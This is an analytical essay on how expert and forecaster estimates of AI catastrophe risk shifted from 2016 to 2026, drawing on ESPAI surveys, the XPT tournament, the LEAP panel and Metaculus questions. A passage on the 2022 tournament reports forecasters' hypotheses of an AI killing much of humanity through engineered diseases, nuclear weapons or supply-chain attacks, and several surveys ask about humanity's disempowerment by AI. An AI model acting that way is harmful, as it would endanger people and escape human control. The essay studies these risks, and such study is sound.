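Views on rapid self-improvement changed even less. ESPAI describes the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave this argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. Sacks' case against the doomers in 2025 was that no such take-off was happening. If many researchers came to agree with him, their answers to this question should have changed after October 2023.

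All this counts against the idea that estimates follow attention, at least among people who work on AI. They may be unusual, because the availability cascade that Kuran and Sunstein described depends on people who have little information of their own. Researchers who publish at NeurIPS knew plenty about AI before newspapers began covering it heavily. But only 10% of respondents in 2023 had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and a year of alarming headlines could presumably have swayed most of the others.

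The constant 5% median is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it seems. In 2022, 48% of the 559 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. If about a dozen more had done so, the median would probably have been 10%, and it would have halved by the 2023 survey. In 2023, 38% gave at least 10% and 58% gave at least 5%, so the median was 5%. The means and these shares are more informative, and on one question both fell.

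### The fall on the "extremely bad" question

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that surveyed researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell by ten percentage points. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely change the share by more than five points. These declines could support the view that informed people began to reassess the risk before the public lost interest.

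But the mean in 2016 was also 9%, so the 2022 mean of 14% stands out. A small number of very pessimistic respondents raised it considerably. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) shows that the share giving an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Those respondents, about 50 people, contributed at least 4.5 of the 14 points in the mean. In 2023 only one respondent in ten gave a probability of 25% or more. The most pessimistic answers in the series therefore came from the summer before ChatGPT, the opposite of what we would expect if headlines were driving them.

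The change in venues is an obvious possible explanation for the fall in "extremely bad" answers, since the 2023 sample included many people who hadn't published at NeurIPS or ICML. Comparing only authors from those two conferences in both years would test this. Grace and colleagues say that these authors, who made up 58% of the 2023 sample, had very similar opinions to the full sample, but their detailed comparison covers only predictions of when AI will reach various milestones. They don't report whether the fall also appears in this group, though anyone could check using the public anonymised data.

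The new venues probably can't explain the whole fall. If the NeurIPS and ICML authors' answers hadn't changed, their mean would still be 14%, and the other 42% of respondents would need a mean of about 2% to bring the overall mean down to 9%. Only 24% of those other respondents could have given an estimate of at least 10%, half the rate among the NeurIPS and ICML authors. These would be very large differences between groups whose forecasts for high-level machine intelligence were only about three months apart.

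The extinction questions make the fall harder to interpret. Many of the same people answered them, so if the 2023 respondents were simply less worried about AI, these answers should have fallen too. A fall in the same proportion would have taken the means from 15.7% and 20.5% to about 10% and 13%, but the 2023 means were 16.2% and 19.4%. A general loss of concern about AI wouldn't explain why only the answers to the other question fell substantially.

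AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, which might have affected some answers more than others. The answers are also not entirely consistent with each other. The survey gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, yet in 2023 the mean probability was 16% for extinction or disempowerment and 9% for all extremely bad outcomes. One possible reason is that people with no firm view tend to spread their probability evenly over the options they are given. This pulls their answers towards 20% each when there are five outcomes, but towards 50% when the question is about a single event.

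### The missing 2024 results

The fourth round of ESPAI took place in 2024, when attention to extinction was falling and AI systems were still improving, so its results would be the most useful that ESPAI could provide. On 28 July 2025, AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for anything more recent than the 2023 survey. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, replied two days later that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods listed the results as "coming soon!" later that year, and still did in June 2026.

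The published series therefore has two data points from before the surge of attention, one near its peak, and none from the decline or the return. Nobody can tell from it whether machine learning researchers lowered their estimates as attention declined. The 5% figure reflects what respondents thought in October 2023, before three years of rapid progress.

The 2024 survey data, if published, could help show whether researchers' estimates of AI risk have changed. If as many people answered the broadest extinction question as in 2023, the comparison could detect a change of about two percentage points in the mean. A fall of at least that size on all the risk questions would be the first good evidence that the field as a whole had reassessed the risk. Level or rising estimates would suggest that the politicians and commentators who lost interest in 2024 weren't following the researchers. AI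 Impacts took only about three months to publish a preprint of the 2023 results, but the longer delay this time is little indication of what the 2024 results will be.

### What other surveys can add

Filling the gap with other surveys of AI researchers can be misleading, as one from 2019 shows. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed authors from the same two conferences as ESPAI and also asked them for the probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median was 2%. Placed between ESPAI's results of 5% in both 2016 and 2022, it would look as if concern fell and then recovered. But Zhang and colleagues had changed the wording of many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, and AI Impacts warns against direct comparison for that reason. The three-point difference may be due to wording alone.

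The largest recent survey of AI researchers, published by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025, is even harder to compare. AI Impacts says it had 53% more respondents than ESPAI's 2023 round, which implies about 4,250. However, only 4% of the people contacted responded, and O'Donovan and colleagues apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts also criticizes them for choosing whom to invite by a method that outsiders can't check, and for not reporting any attempt to measure or reduce response bias. AI Impacts runs ESPAI, so it had a reason to stress a rival survey's faults. Even so, the difference in response rates alone would make a combined series unreliable. If O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents seemed calmer than ESPAI's, opinion could have changed by 2025, or a different kind of researcher could have replied.

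Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is more useful for understanding the reasons for people's estimates. He surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups: those who see AI as a tool that people can control, and those who see it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Most of the sample (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

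This bears on whether low estimates come from a reassessment. People can't have rejected an argument they have never encountered, so much of the lack of concern in Field's sample probably didn't come from rejecting the standard case for worry. Some of these experts may have avoided the literature because they already found its conclusion absurd, and others may know the argument by another name. Field surveyed people only once, so he can't show whether anyone's opinion had changed. His 78% figure also measures agreement with a statement about what researchers should do, which can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

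Older surveys are also hard to compare. In 2022, 36% of researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 17% of 216 computer science professors were pessimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". Grace and colleagues cite both surveys. They asked different people different questions, so the two figures don't show that concern halved in a year.

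### Objections to the 5% figure

Most critics of ESPAI think its estimates are too high. Their most common complaint is that people who worry about AI are more likely to respond. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but only 15% of the people contacted responded. The true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 6%, if no nonrespondents would have given that answer, to about 91%, if all of them would have. The published 38% is accurate for the whole group only if nonrespondents would have answered much like respondents.

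AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that the people who didn't answer would have given similar estimates. The invitation didn't mention risk, and extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, many of them probably before they reached that page. Of those who started answering, 95% reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried, the median estimate would still have been 5%.

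AI Impacts' best reply is its separate analysis of respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. At most, the subject had come up in conversation a few times. These people are unlikely to have filled in a survey because they were afraid of AI, yet their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. The median was 9% among those who had thought about the subject a lot. So campaigners can't be responsible for the 5% median, although they might raise the mean.

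This doesn't rule out every kind of response bias. People who agree to answer speculative questions may be more open to strange possibilities than people who don't respond, whether or not they have thought about AI risk before. Some researchers also refuse on principle. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why, and two of the twelve who used it said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. They complained, among other things, that long-term risks get attention at the expense of systemic problems. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common such refusals are.

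AI Impacts also compared 369 people who responded in 2023 with 589 who didn't, using public information about them. Women, people in industry, highly cited authors and researchers in Asia were less likely to respond. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, twice the figure for North America and Europe, so correcting for Asia's lower response rate would raise the overall estimate. The comparison is reassuring about the makeup of the sample, but the nonrespondents' views on extinction are unknown.

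The wording of the questions also affects the answers. In both 2022 and 2023, respondents gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment through losing control of AI than to the same outcomes from AI advances of any kind. These answers are inconsistent, since the broader category contains the narrower one. In 2022 AI Impacts thought the gap might be noise, or might come from people's tendency to find a specific story more convincing than a vague one. The gap returned in 2023 with several times as many answers, so noise now seems less likely. AI Impacts handles such problems by asking each question in several ways and publishing all the results, which is honest but leaves open which version to believe. If naming a cause can move the median from 5% to 10%, the most we can say is that the typical researcher doesn't think the risk is negligible.

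Even that might be too strong if researchers write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Most of them have no training in forecasting. In one study, college graduates gave estimates of extinction from AI that were nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone using whole numbers would write 0 or 1 for a tiny risk, and that this wouldn't explain the many people who gave 10% or more. It also notes that researchers who have thought more about the subject give slightly higher answers, though more practice with small probabilities should lower them. I see no problem with the first point, but the second is weaker because people who fear AI have more reason to think about it. The AI experts in the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, gave a median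 of 3% for extinction by 2100, which is the same order of magnitude as 5%.

It is also unclear how much of the 5% refers to extinction. The extinction questions include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and AI Impacts has seen comments from respondents who had outcomes other than extinction in mind. It concedes that literal extinction might be a small part of the total. Headlines that say researchers see a 5% chance of everyone dying therefore overstate the survey's findings.

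Some people distrust the survey because Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for it, both support work on AI risk. AI Impacts says that it has little reason to please them because money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. The first point isn't very reassuring, since the money may be easy to find because worried funders like the results. A better reply is that AI Impacts tried different logos and affiliations on its 2022 invitations, including some with no logo, and saw no consistent effect on response rates, though it admits that this wasn't a careful experiment.

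### Objections to the trend

Many of these objections matter much less if the question is whether estimates changed. A survey that overstates the risk by the same amount every time will still show a fall when there is one. A bias distorts the trend only if it changes between rounds, and the sponsor, the vague invitation and the wording of the main questions were much the same in 2022 and 2023.

Only 73% of the people who started the 2022 survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023, so AI Impacts' strongest reassurance about dropout applies to only one of the two years. If the people who left early would have given a mean of 5% on the broadest extinction question in both rounds, including them would put the mean at 12.8% in 2022 and 15.6% in 2023, a rise of almost three points that does not appear in the published figures. If they were more worried than average, including them would produce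 a fall instead. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and this uncertainty is about as large as the sampling error.

The survey also became better known after articles in the *New York Times* and *The Economist* cited the 2022 results, so by October 2023 more researchers could have guessed what a survey from AI Impacts would ask. That might have attracted researchers worried about AI or put off those irritated by the survey, and either would raise the estimates. Adding four venues worked against this by bringing in people who were less likely to have taken the survey before. If publicity did attract more worried respondents, researchers overall may have become slightly less worried in 2023 even though the survey's extinction estimates stayed level.

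The medians may also have stayed steady because researchers favor round numbers. If many use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", they may keep writing 5% even after their view of the risk has changed quite a lot. This can't fully explain the results, because the means on the extinction questions, which depend on every answer, were also steady. But it is another reason not to treat three identical medians as proof that nobody changed their mind.

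Asking the same people again would avoid some of these difficulties. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or Zhang and colleagues' survey, and gave them questions they had answered before. Comparing the matched answers can show whether individual researchers changed their minds between 2016 and 2022, but not whether they did so between 2023 and 2026, the period in dispute.

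## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two large studies that cover AI catastrophe. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and experienced forecasters gave their final estimates in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025, and its members estimated the risk of catastrophe in May and June 2026. Neither study has such an estimate from the years in between, so neither can show directly whether people became less worried in 2024. But XPT shows how little argument changes forecasters' estimates, and the same LEAP members have twice estimated how much AI will change the world.

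### The 2022 tournament

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the XPT, described its origins to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He and the psychologist Philip Tetlock applied for funding in 2021, after the philosopher Toby Ord published his personal estimates of various threats to humanity. They found no systematic attempt to ask a large group of people about such threats. They then spent about six months on definitions, because earlier discussions of "AI risk" covered everything from annoyance to extinction.

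The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The superforecasters had top accuracy records in earlier tournaments, where the questions were mostly about geopolitics and covered no more than about the next two years. The experts worked on various threats to humanity, and about 30 specialised in AI. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute offered prizes for written explanations that helped others forecast better.

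The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts about extinction, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions that looked beyond 2030. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommends this method when the true answer will come too late to be useful. Each participant gave her own estimate, predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and was scored on how well she predicted their answers. If the experts' median was 12%, someone who had predicted 10% scored better than someone who had predicted 3%, whatever either of them believed about the risk.

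Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to find out what others think, but it doesn't directly reward an honest estimate of their own. It may also favour people who know the group well. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may already have known. People with high scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth of scorers, the median for AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3%. If reciprocal scoring identifies good long-range forecasters, the lower estimates deserve more weight, but it will take decades to find out whether it does.

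The XPT used the usual definition of a catastrophe, the death of 10% of humanity. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing one by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. The medians for extinction, which included any fall in the population to below 5,000, were 0.38% and 3%. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but about a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

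The teams disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. Sceptics pointed to the poor record of past predictions and thought current methods might need another breakthrough, while others said recent progress had been faster than expected. The teams also disagreed about whether AI could kill so many people. Worried forecasters listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI system might need to succeed only once. Sceptics replied that people would fight back, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions who live in remote places. That reply is a stronger argument against extinction than against the death of a tenth of humanity, which may be why both groups thought extinction much less likely.

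The AI experts were not a random sample of people who work on AI. The organisers recruited on the Effective Altruism Forum with *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which asked applicants for their views on existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement whose members often worry about AI catastrophe, and 42% of XPT's experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader quoted both figures from the tournament's report in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. The 12% median could easily have been lower with a different group of experts.

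### Argument changed few estimates

The tournament was meant to have experts and superforecasters talk until they converged on good predictions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views, even though participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

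Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if people were patiently weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were seeking support for what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

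Some participants gave more practical reasons in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. They had to argue in written threads, and one often waited more than a week for a reply from teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames. Better discussions might not have helped much, though. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also found little agreement after sceptical and worried forecasters had each spent 25 to 100 hours on the subject.

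Four months of paid argument barely changed the tournament participants' estimates, so a few articles mocking fears of AI catastrophe probably wouldn't have lowered them in 2024, and alarming headlines probably wouldn't have raised them much in 2023. But participants were already thinking about extinction when they gave their first estimates, and the tournament ended before ChatGPT was released. It therefore tested how people respond to arguments, and provides little evidence about how they respond to a sudden change in attention or in AI itself.

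People who gave a high risk for AI also tended to give high risks for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that some of these estimates depend only partly on AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this might reflect different beliefs about how fragile the world is. Someone whose estimate comes mainly from such a belief has little reason to change it when a new model is released or press coverage declines.

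### AI progress surprised the forecasters

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could compare forecasts with outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three standard tests of language models, the average probability given to the actual results was 9.7% among superforecasters and 24.6% among experts.

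The same people were too optimistic about green energy, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

Anyone who gave a low estimate of catastrophe in 2022 because they expected slow progress therefore had a reason to raise it by 2025. A survey after the tournament, reported by Hadshar, suggests how much. The superforecasters who answered it had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.225%. When told to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, they gave a 1% chance of extinction. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. The later question covered extinction from any cause, so other dangers may account for some of the increase.

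Much better AI arrived and no catastrophe followed, which is a possible reason to lower an estimate. Sacks' argument was partly of this kind. But this reason would have to outweigh the surprise at how fast AI had improved. It is also little evidence for or against the sceptics' other argument in 2022, that killing so many people would be very difficult, because nothing that happened by 2025 had tested that.

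The check on accuracy doesn't show that the AI experts were right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. Their accuracy on these questions also did not correlate significantly with their estimates of long-term risk.

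### The panel that began in 2025

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he hoped to track beliefs about existential risk over time, much as economists have tracked inflation forecasts since the 1960s. LEAP makes this possible for AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its first 339 experts included highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public also take part. The institute plans to survey them monthly for at least three years and to repeat earlier questions from the second year.

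LEAP pays participants partly according to their accuracy on questions that will have answers soon. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

However, fewer than a tenth of the experts on the institute's lists of candidates took part. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that participants resemble the candidates in observable ways, but they can't correct for participants being more or less worried than similar people who ignored the invitation. Open Philanthropy, which helped fund ESPAI, also supported LEAP. As with ESPAI, these problems matter less for measuring change.

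LEAP's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the same definition of catastrophe as XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for separate estimates depending on how quickly AI progresses by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

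Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would be more dangerous because governments and societies would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into taking precautions.

Many respondents do expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The most commonly expected causes were cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. A person can therefore think that AI will probably cause a serious disaster and still give a very low estimate of catastrophe. These estimates can't be compared with those in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a single survey of 272 experts,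 because it used a different threshold. That threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

### Comparing 2022 with 2026

The table shows the median probability of an AI catastrophe by each date.

| Group and year | Assumed AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | None | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
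| XPT AI experts, 2022 | None | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Slow to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Rapid to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A quick reading suggests that experts became less worried. AI experts gave 12% in 2022 without assuming anything about the pace of progress, while LEAP's experts gave only 10% in 2026 even when assuming rapid progress. Their overall estimate must be lower still, since they don't think rapid progress is certain.

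We can roughly estimate how much lower from LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025. On average, experts gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If moderate progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress and no more dangerous than rapid progress, the overall risk is between 3.8% and 7.8% by 2100, and between 0.3% and 0.7% by 2030. The 2030 range is close to or above the 0.35% that XPT's AI experts gave, even though their forecast covered almost four more years. The estimate therefore seems to have fallen for 2100 but not for 2030.

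These figures are very approximate because they combine averages from one survey with medians from another almost a year later, and experts may have changed their expectations in between. The scenario question was also unusual because it asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest to reality. A panelist could be sure that progress would be moderate and still answer 23% for the rapid scenario because she expected 23% of the panel to choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of the results after readers pointed this out, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

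The larger problem is that XPT and LEAP surveyed different people. XPT had about 30 AI experts, and many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, and the institute chose them in a different way. In 2022, the medians of AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of more than five, although both groups answered the same question in the same months and could read each other's arguments. The choice of experts could easily explain a difference between 12% and a figure below 10%.

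Measuring AI risk as a share of all catastrophic risk removes some of this difference, because people who fear AI tend to fear other threats too. LEAP's median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. In XPT, the AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe, which is 60% of the 20% chance that the median expert in the whole tournament gave to a catastrophe from any cause. This comparison is also rough, because the two XPT figures come from different sets of experts, but it gives no clear sign that experts came to see AI as a smaller part of the danger.

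### People who answered twice

LEAP has better evidence about expectations of AI's impact. In the summer of 2025, the institute asked panel members to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes as great as the rise of humans.

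Each person divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level. Someone who put 50% on level 7 and 50% on level 8 would have an expected level of 7.5. The Forecasting Research Institute asked again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their averages.

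| Group | Summer 2025 | April to May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.39 is equivalent to every superforecaster moving 39 percentage points of probability up one level. The outcome that superforecasters most often chose as likeliest changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by 2026. About 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, 11% lowered it by more than one point, and 74% stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

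The same people answered both times, so changes in who took part can't explain the rise. Attention to extinction is also an unlikely cause, because the first answers came near the end of the decline in attention, and the second came before the AI company employees' letter of July 2026 and long before Coxon's resignation. But AI was improving quickly. When the second survey opened, the best system on a benchmark run by the AI testing organisation METR could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that this length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

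News about AI in general kept increasing, so it could still have had some effect. But members of the public changed their estimates least, and they probably rely on the news more than AI experts do.

The superforecasters may also have been learning from the experts. The institute shows participants how their forecasts compare with other people's, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 points. But this can't explain why the experts' expectations rose.

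### Impact and danger

Forecasters can expect AI to have a larger impact without expecting it to be more dangerous. Silver's scale ranks technologies by how much they change society, so level 9 could include either AI that cured most diseases or AI that put a dictator in charge of the world. LEAP's tenth survey covered the benefits of AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes forecasts that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy and prevent more than a million deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate.

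The groups that expected the most impact were also the most optimistic about it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the eighth survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact more than any other group, but since most of them thought the effect would be positive, it would be wrong to describe this change as growing alarm.

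Still, a person who comes to expect faster progress may raise her overall estimate of catastrophe even if her conditional estimates stay the same. The medians from the ninth survey show how large this effect could be. Suppose that progress can only be slow, with a 2% risk of catastrophe by 2100, or rapid, with a 10% risk. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 20% chance has an overall estimate of:

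0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

If impressive new models persuade her that rapid progress has a 50% chance, her overall estimate becomes:

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

That is a rise of two thirds, with the same view of the danger in each case.

The 3.6% and 6% figures are illustrative, not LEAP estimates. The calculation leaves out moderate progress, and combining medians doesn't generally give the median person's overall view. For example, three forecasters might give rapid progress a 60%, 20% and 10% chance. They might put the risk at 3%, 10% and 40% if progress is rapid, and at 2%, 1% and 5% if it is slow. The medians are 20%, 10% and 2%, which combine to give 3.6% as before. But the forecasters' own overall estimates are 2.6%, 2.8% and 8.5%, so the median is 2.8%.

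The same arithmetic can also lower an estimate. A forecaster who decided in 2024 that AI progress was stalling might have cut her chance of rapid progress from 50% to 20%, and her overall estimate would have fallen from 6% to 3.6%. She would really have changed her mind, but only about how fast AI would improve. She should have raised her estimate again once the next models showed that progress hadn't stalled.

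If LEAP repeated both the catastrophe question and the scenario question, it could separate changes of mind about danger from changes of mind about speed. The ninth survey closed a month before the AI company employees' letter and three months before Coxon resigned, so its answers are a useful baseline for measuring the effect of the surge in attention.

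## Open forecasting platforms and prediction markets

On an open forecasting platform, anyone can forecast an event and change their forecast at any time. These platforms could therefore show how opinion about AI catastrophe has changed from week to week since 2023, which an annual survey can't do. The longest-running questions are on Metaculus, where people state probabilities, and Manifold, where they bet play money.

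The Metaculus forecast of AI catastrophe more than doubled between mid-2022 and mid-2023, stayed fairly high through 2024, then fell by about a third in the first eight months of 2025. Its main component was still low in mid-2026. The fall looks like a late response to fading attention, but a change in who was forecasting could also have caused much of it.

### How the platforms arrive at a number

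Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast, gives newer ones more weight, and publishes the median as its "community prediction". It also calculates a separate figure that gives more weight to people with good track records. The two figures can be far apart. The community's forecasts implied a 15% chance of AI catastrophe in July 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten. The track-record figure was 6.16% on 24 September, according to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the questions' creator. Putting both numbers in one series would make the risk appear to fall by more than half in two months, even though they were calculated differently.

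On Manifold, people buy YES or NO shares in a question. A YES share pays one unit of play money, called mana, if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read its price as a probability. Someone who thinks an event is 30% likely should buy YES at 20%, which pushes the price up.

Prediction market prices can move before news is public. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* describes a May 2023 market on whether another well-known statement about AI risk would appear that month. People who had seen the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement bought YES about a week before its release.

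### The Metaculus series on global catastrophes

A user called Tamay opened Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) in October 2018. The main question, Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), covers a fall of that size "during any period of 5 years", from any cause. A companion question is whether such a catastrophe, if it occurs, will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". The catastrophe must result principally from the deployment of AI systems, so a pandemic that someone engineered with AI help might not count.

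Multiplying the two answers gives the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. In October 2024, Metaculus had the chance of a global catastrophe at 30% and AI's share at 37%:

0.30 × 0.37 = 11.1%

In August 2025 the figures were 35%, from 398 forecasters, and 25%, from 415:

0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75%

The table also includes Astral Codex Ten's figures for 2022 and 2023 and figures from *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a post from about early 2025. AI's share in the Astral Codex Ten figures is calculated by division.

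| Date | Global catastrophe by 2100 | AI's share | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| July 2023 | 38% | 39% | 15% |
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 11% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 13% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 25% | 9% |
| About June 2026 | – | 25% | – |

The mid-2026 share comes from 468 forecasters on Metaculus. If the chance of a global catastrophe was still about 35%, the risk from AI was still about 9%. The series has no dated values from after the AI employees' letter of July 2026 or Coxon's resignation, so it can't show whether forecasts rose when attention returned.

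These products are rough because they multiply medians from questions answered by different people. In autumn 2024 the medians on Metaculus and in Tamay's series were 30% and 35%, which multiply to 10.5%. The means were 36.1% and 40.2%, which multiply to 14.5%. A change of one or two percentage points in the last column of the table is therefore meaningless, though a fall from 13% to 9% is harder to dismiss.

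The rise up to 2023 appears in both kinds of Metaculus forecast. The track-record figure for AI catastrophe doubled from 3.06% in June 2022 to 6.16% in September 2023. The figure for nuclear war also rose, from 1.87% to 2.86%, but the figure for engineered pandemics fell from 2.21% to 1.52%, so forecasters had not become more pessimistic about every risk. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) also used public forecasts and polls, and found that people saw more risk in human-level AI than in other existential threats.

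These forecasters responded to the events of 2023 in a way that the machine learning researchers in ESPAI didn't. They may have been reacting to the headlines or to GPT-4. But Astral Codex Ten also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few XPT participants in May 2023, most didn't want to change their forecasts. So the Metaculus figure may have risen partly because worried people joined.

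The timing of the later fall fits neither simple explanation well. Public searches about AI extinction were already dropping in late 2023, but the share of catastrophic risk that forecasters attributed to AI was about as high in early 2025 as in July 2023. It fell only in the following months, when the subject had almost disappeared from politics in Washington. Forecasters may have been following politics rather than public interest, or they may have had their own reasons, but the aggregate forecast doesn't record them.

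### How bad a catastrophe would be

Another question in the series is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would reduce the population by at least 95%. Forecasts on this question fell much further. A comment apparently from 2023 on the Manifold market *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* gives the Metaculus figure as 75%. The figure was 65% in September 2024, about 50% in early 2025 and 22% in August 2025, but had risen to 30% by mid-2026.

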